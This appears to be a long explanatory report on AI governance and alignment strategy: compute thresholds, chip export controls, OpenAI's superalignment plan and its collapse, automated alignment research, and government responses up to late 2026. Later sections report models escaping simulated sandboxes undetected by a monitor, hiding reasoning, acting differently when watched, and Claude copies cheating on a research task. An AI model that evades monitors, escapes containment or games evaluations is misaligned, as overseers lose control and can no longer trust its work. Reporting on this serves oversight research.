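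| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 10²⁶, for models with secret weights | Get a licence to export the weights | The government never enforced it and repealed it in November 2026 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Report on new models and on safety incidents; publish a safety framework if annual revenue is over $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10²⁶, with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

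The 2023 order came closest to what the early papers had proposed. Besides setting a threshold for models, it required owners of very large computing clusters to tell the government each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster just large enough to be reported could perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days at full theoretical speed. The reporting requirement would have started a national register of AI hardware, but it ended with the order.

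### How to work out a model's training compute

Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which are short pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

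6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost four times the European threshold, but well below the American ones.

DeepSeek released its V3 model five months later. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so the smaller number belongs in the formula. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

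DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute above which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The largest Llama was trained with more than ten times as much compute as V3, so the presumption applies to Llama and not to V3, even though V3 beat it on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate held, performance that took 10²⁵ operations to reach at the end of 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ at the end of 2026.

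Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when people use it. In January 2025 DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The extra training cost about a twentieth as much as V3's. R1 solved 80% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 39% for V3, but remained far below the European threshold. An answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 100 times as much computing as one of 500 tokens, but the thresholds cover only the computing used in training.

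Gavin Newsom, California's governor, raised a similar objection when he vetoed an earlier bill in 2024. He said a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but imposed lighter duties than the vetoed bill.

Supporters such as Lennart Heim, one of Sastry's co-authors, defend thresholds as a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Regulators can then look more closely at the few models that exceed the threshold. The European Commission can also change its threshold and apply the same duties to a model below it.

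A compute threshold is a good defence against new dangers, because the first model with a dangerous ability will probably come from a developer that uses enormous amounts of compute. It is much worse at catching the models that follow, because other developers will later reach the same ability with less. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore recommends that governments make developers report their models' capabilities as well as their hardware stocks. It also urges governments to act before AI can automate AI research, because after that they would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

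### Whether the proposals caused the policies

The official reasons for the export controls mainly concerned military rivalry. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes their aim as thwarting Chinese policies that put commercial advances in chips and AI to military use. Shavit noted in 2023 that the Commerce Department had also cited human rights abuses. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said three weeks before the first controls that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The statement on the latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also gives national security as the reason and does not mention accidents or model testing.

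Shavit, by contrast, hoped that if China could prove it was using chips for agreed purposes, the two governments might be able to "prevent or reverse future restrictions". His paper also came out five months after the first controls, so it cannot have caused them.

CSET is a much more likely influence, since its papers were about national security from the start and recommended much of what the government later did. In 2021, its founding director, Jason Matheny, and a senior fellow, Tarun Chhabra, took senior White House posts in technology and national security, and Khan joined the National Security Council. The motives also overlapped, because CSET's first $55 million came from Open Philanthropy, which was worried about extreme risks from AI.

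The United States had begun to restrict Chinese access to chip technology before CSET published anything on the subject. Hwang wrote in 2018 that export controls would play a significant role, and listed them among the tools governments already had. Most likely, some controls would have come without CSET, and CSET helped aim them at AI chips and the tools for making them.

The authors' influence on thresholds is easier to trace. A July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, co-written by Shavit and Whittlestone among others, suggested 10²⁶ operations as one simple way to define the models it covered. President Biden's order used the same number three months later. *Politico* reported that RAND, by then run by Matheny, had helped to shape the order's reporting requirements. These were also closer to the authors' aims, since they required developers to tell the government about safety tests.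 ChatGPT had made officials much more interested in such ideas, so the papers probably had more influence on how governments regulated AI than on whether they did.

### What the chip controls have achieved

The controls probably account for part of the months-long gap between the best Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

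The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from competing. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026) reports that Chinese models' share of the text that AI processes worldwide rose from about 1% in 2025 to about 30% in 2026. FDD Action campaigns for tighter controls, so it has a reason to stress the threat. The increase also reflects price more than capability, because many customers choose a cheap open model that is good enough. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have made limited progress towards their goals.

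Smuggling is one reason. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia's chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is so wide because nobody tracks chips after their sale in the way Shavit proposed. Chips can be counted in principle, but the US government has not tracked them well enough to know where they are.

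The shortage of chips also pushed Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently, much as Hwang had predicted. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule, and wrote low-level software to work around their slow links. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with many more chips can use them too. Efficiency therefore helps a developer that is short of chips to keep going but does not by itself close the gap, although some critics concluded that the controls had backfired.

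The controls may have a larger drawback in the long run. CSIS finds that they have clearly sped up China's long-standing effort to make its own chips. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who accuse American officials of stretching the meaning of national security and expect the pressure to speed up China's switch to domestic chips. A state newspaper would say this whether or not it was true, but 600,000 undelivered H200s suggest that Beijing is serious about switching. FDD Action thinks China is making progress on memory and on packaging, the assembly of chips into working units, but that Congress can still slow its progress on processors.

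If China succeeds, the plan's premise that a few suppliers in friendly countries make all the important chips will no longer be true. The United States could not then keep chips from China or use its own sales records to learn how many China had. An agreement on AI safety would depend on China opening its factories to inspectors, and several years of American policy have given China reasons to refuse.

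Defenders of the controls can answer that the controls gave Washington something to bargain with. Shavit had imagined a deal in which China would get chips in return for checks on how it used them. The H200 arrangement was the best opportunity so far to try this. The American government asked for a quarter of the revenue and for tests to confirm that the chips were not too powerful, but it did not ask for a way to verify what Chinese developers trained on them.

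## OpenAI's four-year plan to solve superalignment

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to align superintelligence. It thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and it admitted that it had no way to control such a system. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

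The team planned first to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person. Many copies of it would then work out how to align smarter systems. Carl Shulman had made a similar suggestion to MIRI in 2013. OpenAI said it would consider the problem solved only when its evidence convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety.

### Why use AI to align AI

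OpenAI trained ChatGPT largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This works only if people can tell which answer is better, and nobody could properly check a million lines of complicated code written by a superintelligence.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) interviewed Leike about the plan three weeks after the announcement. Leike thought a fast takeoff was reasonably likely, and wanted automated researchers that could do the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week if one happened. His team had about 20 people, and he doubted it would ever have more than 100.

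To get that much work out of AI, Leike wanted it to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If AI takes over a share f of the work and people still do the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole can go at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half of it can at most double the speed, while automating 99% allows up to a hundredfold gain and 99.9% up to a thousandfold one.

He also thought automation would help alignment research more than capabilities research, because far fewer people worked on alignment. An automated researcher would not have to compete with other companies' products, so OpenAI could accept a less capable one if that made it easier to trust.

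Filan objected that an AI that can do this research has to be creative, plan ahead and understand misalignment very well, so it may already be the dangerous system the research is supposed to make safe. Leike answered that this depends on which abilities appear first, and that researchers would have to find out by testing. They could measure how well a model lies or copies itself out of a company's computers, and compare that with how useful it is for research. He also thought the AI could do the research as small, separate tasks and would not need long-term goals of its own. Filan doubted this, because even choosing the next experiment takes some idea of where the research is going.

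The entrepreneur Liron Shapira rejected the whole approach in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. Leike himself called the plan "somewhat crazy", because it used AI to solve a problem that OpenAI was creating by building AI, but he knew of no better one.

### How the team meant to check its AI

The team planned to combine several methods, so that a mistake one of them missed might show up in another:

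- Scalable oversight. One AI helps people judge another AI's work. A person may overlook a bug in a long program but recognise it once an assistant points it out.
- Generalisation. Researchers train an AI on cases that people can judge, and study how it behaves on cases that they can't.
- Interpretability. Researchers look inside the network for signs of trouble, such as a hidden plan to deceive. A large model has too many parts for people to examine, so the team wanted AI to do most of the looking.
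- Stress tests. The team deliberately trains a deceptive model with a harmless goal, then checks whether the other methods catch it. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into your building and shake your hand.

Scalable oversight depends on the assistant reporting the problems it knows about. Leike's test was to plant a flaw in a piece of work and train one copy of a model to tell the flawed version from the good one. If that copy usually spots the flaw but an assistant built from the same model seldom mentions it, the assistant is leaving out flaws it could have reported. Filan worried that training might produce assistants whose criticisms merely sounded good to people. Leike agreed that this was a central problem and wanted to measure how often it happened.

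### The weak-to-strong experiment

Because there was no superintelligence to experiment on yet, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superintelligence.

They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it answer new questions, with some mistakes. They then trained the large model on the small model's answers. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could have done. The result is the share of the performance gap recovered:

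(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, a large student trained on its answers gets 70%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 80%. The student has recovered 10 of the 20 points, or half the gap. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

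A student model can do better than its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from text. A model that can write a complicated program probably has some ability to judge whether the program does what the user asked for, so the supervisor only has to show it which question to answer.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Effect of the best extra method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Raised the result from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
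| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% in some cases where the two models were closer in size | Clear improvement, mostly for large students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Added 10 to 20 percentage points |

The extra method for the language questions rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. GPT-4 trained with this method performed almost as well as GPT-3.5, although its supervisor was about as good as GPT-2.

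The poor result on preferences matters most, because developers train their chatbots with a model that predicts people's preferences. The method that helped with chess resembles the four-year plan, which would use each generation of AI to align the next. The researchers used a small model to train a slightly larger one, which then trained a larger one still. This helped only slightly with language questions and not at all with preferences.

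Burns and colleagues listed two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. First, a future model trained on human writing will have learned to predict what people would say, so it may easily repeat its supervisors' mistakes. The large models in the experiment were not good at imitating small ones, and the largest students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Second, the training text probably included human discussions of many of the tasks, but no such examples will exist for superhuman work. They offered their methods as proofs of concept and expected ordinary human feedback to work poorly for superhuman models.

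Later tests supported that caution. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried several variations, and only a version of the confidence method showed possible signs of consistent improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proved limits on how far the student's errors can fall, and these limits depend heavily on how good the weak supervisor is.

### How the team ended

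Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team of about 25 people after ten months. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Most of them thought the problem got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost its most influential advocate. One said the problem had been there from the start.

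Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the July 2023 total every year, a twentieth every year, or very little until the fourth year. The promised amount would also become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more chips. If its computing power tripled, a fifth of the old total would be less than 7% of the new one.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike publicly and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. Kahn noted that they emphasized testing the models OpenAI was developing much more than theories about how to make later ones safe. That is a defensible way to do safety research, but OpenAI had set up the team to work on problems its current models did not yet have.

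John Schulman, another co-founder, took over OpenAI's alignment research, then left for Anthropic in August 2024. By then Sutskever had founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, and Leike had joined Anthropic, where he continued to work on scalable oversight and automated research. The most direct continuation of OpenAI's plan is therefore now at one of the company's main competitors.

### What automated researchers can do in 2026

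At Anthropic, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the 2023 experiment, helped turn it into a test for an automated researcher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude to find better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. Two of the human researchers had spent a week adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. The copies of Claude recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

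Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The next best recovered 75% on mathematics but made programming results worse. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, they found no clear improvement. The two models in the main experiment were tiny by current standards, and the methods probably relied on peculiarities of those models and their data.

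Some copies also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. They also found that Claude did much worse when they made it follow fixed steps, which is evidence against Leike's hope that an automated researcher could work by doing small, separate tasks.

A later study by Anthropic came closer to what the 2023 plan described. Claude looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the kind. On deception it closed 85% on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run.

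In the same study, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is good evidence that a weaker AI can help align a somewhat stronger one. But people can still test models like these, and the researchers did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of Claude's work, but it relied on current models' tendency to reveal such attempts in their written reasoning.

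### Overseeing the models has become harder

That tendency is weakening, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release. "Alignment is not solved", AISI warned on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so people need to be able to track what AI agents are doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make this tracking possible were getting weaker, some faster than AISI had expected.

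*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any reasoning. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

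AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that limit what an AI can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. AISI tested a version without the usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

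These tests show what models can do when told to, but give little evidence of how often they would do it unprompted. They still matter for OpenAI's plan, in which people hand most of the research to an AI and rely on checks to find out whether it is honest. OpenAI warned in a 2023 footnote that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision. AISI later found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

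### The plan seven months before its deadline

The four years end in July 2027, but most of the plan can already be judged.

The team failed as an institution. It depended on OpenAI, a company that sold AI, to give scarce chips to research with no immediate product. Leike had foreseen commercial pressure, telling Filan he feared that a company might have a model worth a billion dollars a week and experts who were not quite sure it was safe. But competition for resources hurt his team long before OpenAI had such a model.

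If Kahn's sources are right, which is likely because they agree with each other, OpenAI did not keep its promise of compute while the team existed. OpenAI could argue that other teams' compute also counts, since the announcement said they would contribute to the work. But because nobody could measure whether OpenAI was keeping the promise, the team had little to appeal to when managers refused its requests.

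The forecast that AI would do research has held up much better. In 2023 OpenAI had tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found it not smart enough to help much. By Anthropic's own count, Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. AI can also take over running experiments and writing code, the kind of work Leike expected it to learn first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in one test, and that fifteen months later they had nearly mastered the test.

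Leike thought his team's real task was to automate the other kind of work, such as deciding which experiments would help to align AI. Progress on this work is less clear. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, at difficult points in research, Claude's choice of next step matched a human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. METR's staff rejected all the evaluations that models designed for them.

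AI is also far from doing 99% of the work. By the simple formula, handing a quarter of the work to AI could make research at most a third faster. METR estimated a larger gain at Anthropic, a doubling of the pace, presumably in part because AI also speeds up work that people still lead. That is still far below the hundredfold gain Leike wanted.

Under his schedule, the automated researcher would be mostly finished by mid-2026, leaving a year to align superintelligence. In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the superalignment deadline.

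The alignment problem is still unsolved under OpenAI's own test, because researchers disagree about how hard it is and AISI says nobody has solved it. Solving it by July would require a breakthrough that almost all researchers accepted within months. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as saying that whether alignment can be solved once AI fully improves itself is "something we are least certain about".

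Leike had allowed for missing the deadline. If AI progressed slowly, he said, the project would take longer but the problem would also be less urgent. If AI was ready before the safety methods were, OpenAI would have to tell the public and perhaps find a way to get more time. Betting on automated research was reasonable in 2023 and looks better now, but the plan included no way to get more time if the safety methods were late.

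### The wider plan of 2024

Many people in AI safety had a broader plan that did try to buy time. Lawrence Chan, who helped to write METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, described it in 2026 as it had looked to him in mid-2024:

1. Buy time, mainly by getting companies to promise to stop at certain dangers. A less popular option was to help a careful company build a lead of many months and then spend it on safety.
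2. Build AI strong enough to speed up research but not too dangerous to use, and get useful work out of it. The methods for controlling it could be makeshift, as long as they worked on AI that made researchers two or three times as productive.
3. Turn that work into technical and political solutions for superintelligence.

Buying time has gone badly, because companies have weakened their promises and AI has advanced quickly. Chan also thought that the more ambitious technical research, including attempts to explain neural networks in detail, had mostly not succeeded. Getting useful research out of AI has gone better. Chan thought that people had put the least effort into the final step and that many had hoped to improvise it.

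Chan nevertheless concluded in *Have we already lost?* (2026) that the answer was no. Hardly anyone wants to be killed by a misaligned AI, the American public distrusts the industry, and most of the government institutes and company safety teams of 2024 still exist. Anthropic has also become a leading developer, which many people had doubted would happen, so it now seems more plausible that a careful company could have a lead.

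Chan's main reason for hope was that makeshift alignment had worked on more capable models than some people expected. Models were still poor at acting covertly, their written reasoning was fairly honest, and nobody had seen them deliberately sabotage a lab's work. One reader replied that this was at best consistent with forecasts in which AI starts to scheme only once it is more capable.

Chan wrote this before agents escaped inside OpenAI in the summer and before AISI published its December results, but already noted that written reasoning might not stay honest. Both developments weaken the case for relying on makeshift methods. Claude's success in correcting other models strengthens the case for using AI to look for better methods, if people can still tell when the AI cheats.

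## Whether governments would ignore the risk until too late

Governments could have given alignment researchers, including OpenAI's superalignment team, more time by making all developers slow down. Few of the early plans relied on this. Many planners doubted that governments would pay attention to advanced AI before it was too late, although some expected governments to take over its development.

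### What people expected before 2023

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, raised the question in 2013 in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* He began with reasons for hope, which came largely from Carl Shulman. On this view, AI would probably give visible signals before it became dangerous, because performance in most areas of AI improves smoothly. Leaders prepare for dangers they can see coming, such as asteroids, and they would have more selfish reasons to act on AI than on climate change.

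Muehlhauser was not much reassured. He replied that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and he saw more than a 10% chance that AI would give no visible signals. He also expected any safety measures leaders took to be insufficient. In *Elites and AI*, published soon afterwards, he answered the question with "probably not".

That post also collected other people's forecasts, though Muehlhauser warned that they did not represent any particular group. Wei Dai thought there might be "a last-minute scramble by mainstream elites" to slow AI down, probably too late to make a difference. Paul Christiano thought it would become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that AGI was coming, and that governments would worry more about safety as this became clearer.

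The best-known statement of the pessimistic view is Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students responded to the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky attributed this more to fear of looking foolish than to doubt that there was a fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people aren't embarrassed to leave when it sounds, because everyone knows that the others have heard it too.

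He expected AI to produce many warning signs, all of them open to dispute, and concluded that "there isn't going to be a fire alarm". He thought experts would not provide one either. Two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, those asked when machines could do every occupation gave a 50% chance within 121 years, while those asked about every task gave a 50% chance within 44 years, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

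Yudkowsky extended this to governments with what he called the law of continued failure. He argued that a country that protects its bank accounts with only a nine-digit number will not become competent when thieves publish a hundred million of them, because a country able to respond well to that warning would not have needed it. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reprinted the essay's closing lines, which warned that people who waited for agreement would act "too late to help much, in the best case".

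Others expected governments to do a great deal. Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that once prestigious scientists thought superintelligence might be close, intelligence agencies would probably start watching the people working on it. A government could then promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress, and might outlaw civilian work. In *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, Carrigan (2023) quoted this passage as an example of political naivety, arguing in part that Bostrom had overlooked how closely technology firms already worked with the national security services.

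In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) thought there was a decent chance that governments would build AGI first. Unless the generals were very naive, he wrote, the US military would at some point "confiscate the project from Google or Facebook". He allowed for exceptions, such as a takeoff too sudden for anyone to see coming. A commenter on the forum version added that governments might overlook AI, because most were "still in the process of noticing the internet".

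Official documents give some support to both sides. A White House report of October 2016 discussed superintelligence and concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". But Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021, published more than a year before ChatGPT, said the government took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. Governments had therefore heard of the problem before 2023 but had done almost nothing about it.

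### How the expectation shaped the plans

Three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Grace (2022) complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who feared extinction from AI had hardly considered slowing it down. She parodied the conversation she had been hearing for years, in which some people spend a decade and a half trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, then give up. When someone else suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they may be arrogant but "we aren't delusional".

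Grace collected the reasons people gave her for not campaigning to slow AI down. They said a campaign would mostly slow the most careful companies, or the United States, and leave the lead to somebody worse. They thought even AI professors were almost impossible to convince, let alone the public, and that regulators were too ignorant to write good rules. They also said a campaign would offend friends at AI companies whose goodwill seemed valuable. Grace thought people treated any temporary delay as no delay at all.

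Her main reply was that societies often hold back very lucrative technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country has pursued human cloning, even without a treaty. These cases show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because no great power thought a rival would dominate it by cloning people first.

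Some people also feared that governments would listen to warnings about AI. Tomasik reported a friend's worry that officials who understood the stakes would start an arms race sooner, and he consulted two people privately before posting his essay. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point. They agreed that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI, because that would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. Tomasik decided that publicity was not too risky, since films had already made the basic idea familiar. He also thought governments would be more likely to cooperate if they had decades to prepare.

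These doubts made work that needed nobody's permission more attractive. MIRI spoke mainly to people who might do technical research, and FLI kept reporters out of its Puerto Rico conference. In his 2015 email to Musk, Altman said he believed nobody could stop AI, then immediately proposed building it. At the 2018 World Government Summit in Dubai, Bostrom told officials from many countries that they could do little yet to control superintelligence, according to TradeArabia's *Future of superintelligence far from clear* (2018).

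The field also relied on friends inside the companies. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers hardly ever criticised AI companies in public until recently. When he reread an old post that raised the subject, he found he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI.

Many of the planners were mathematicians and programmers, who would probably have chosen technical work even if they had been less pessimistic about governments. But the pessimism gave them a reason not to look for people with other skills.

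### Four claims that can fail separately

"Governments will ignore the risk until too late" can mean any of these:

1. They would not notice that advanced AI might be coming.
2. They would notice, but would not understand that its own developers might lose control of it. They would see only a powerful tool.
3. They would understand this and still do nothing.
4. They would act too late, or in ways that made matters worse.

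The commenter who said that governments had barely noticed the internet was making the first claim. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky mostly doubted that warnings would lead to adequate action, and Dai's scramble is a version of the fourth claim.

### 2023: governments notice

Yudkowsky had predicted that the heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles against fears of extinction from AI when AGI was almost complete. Yann LeCun of Meta did continue to dismiss those fears, but in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three companies closest to AGI, signed a one-sentence statement warning of the risk.

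President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their plans for the largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. It also required officials to write testing guidelines and study whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. Yudkowsky had written that any general panic would be a coincidence, perhaps "set off by a Hollywood movie". The White House was already working on AI before Biden saw the film, so the film was not the main cause of the order.

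Two days after the order, the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models, but developers did not have to submit theirs.

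### 2024 and 2025: some laws pass and the United States turns back

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. The first draft, from 2021, barely covered general-purpose models, and lawmakers wrote most of the rules for the largest ones after ChatGPT came out. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those rules with voluntary codes in late 2023, but failed.

California's legislature passed a stricter bill the same month. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

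Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, then less than fifteen months old, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had never written its requirements into law, so Trump could revoke it alone. Three days later he made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". At the next large summit, in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both declined to sign the final declaration. Within months, both had removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

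The new administration was still aware of AGI, however. In March 2025 the *New York Times* published an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, under the title *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Buchanan thought something fitting the description of AGI would quite likely arrive during Trump's term. Two months later Vance told the newspaper's columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if things went wrong. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chalmers had heard much the same reasoning at West Point some fifteen years earlier.

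Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, said many readers, including senior staff at leading AI companies, had found the government it depicts "unrealistically competent" (quoted in *AI #121 Part 2*).

American states kept passing AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In September Newsom signed SB 53, the lighter successor to the bill he had vetoed. New York passed a similar law. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them.

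### 2026: control over access, and talks with China

The historian Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June that the federal government had resisted the states' initiatives and left the matter to Congress. He saw two races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and no meaningful regulation of either.

The US government had nevertheless begun to control who could use the best models. According to thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the Commerce Department was deciding who got access to Anthropic's Mythos, then the most capable model, and was fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. This is a small step towards the takeover that Tomasik and Bostrom expected, but it only restricts who may use an existing model. Anthropic still decides what to train next.

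When Dario Amodei proposed in November that the government should be able to block risky training, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. Sacks meant that the leading companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors.

The United States and China had been talking about AI since officials met in Geneva in 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

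The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were necessary but did not describe any, and the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in all military decisions made with AI. That would go well beyond the promise on nuclear weapons, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned it.

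On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He cannot compel any country to take part. The Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies had signed two weeks earlier, contains no binding limits.

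### Would earlier advocacy have worked?

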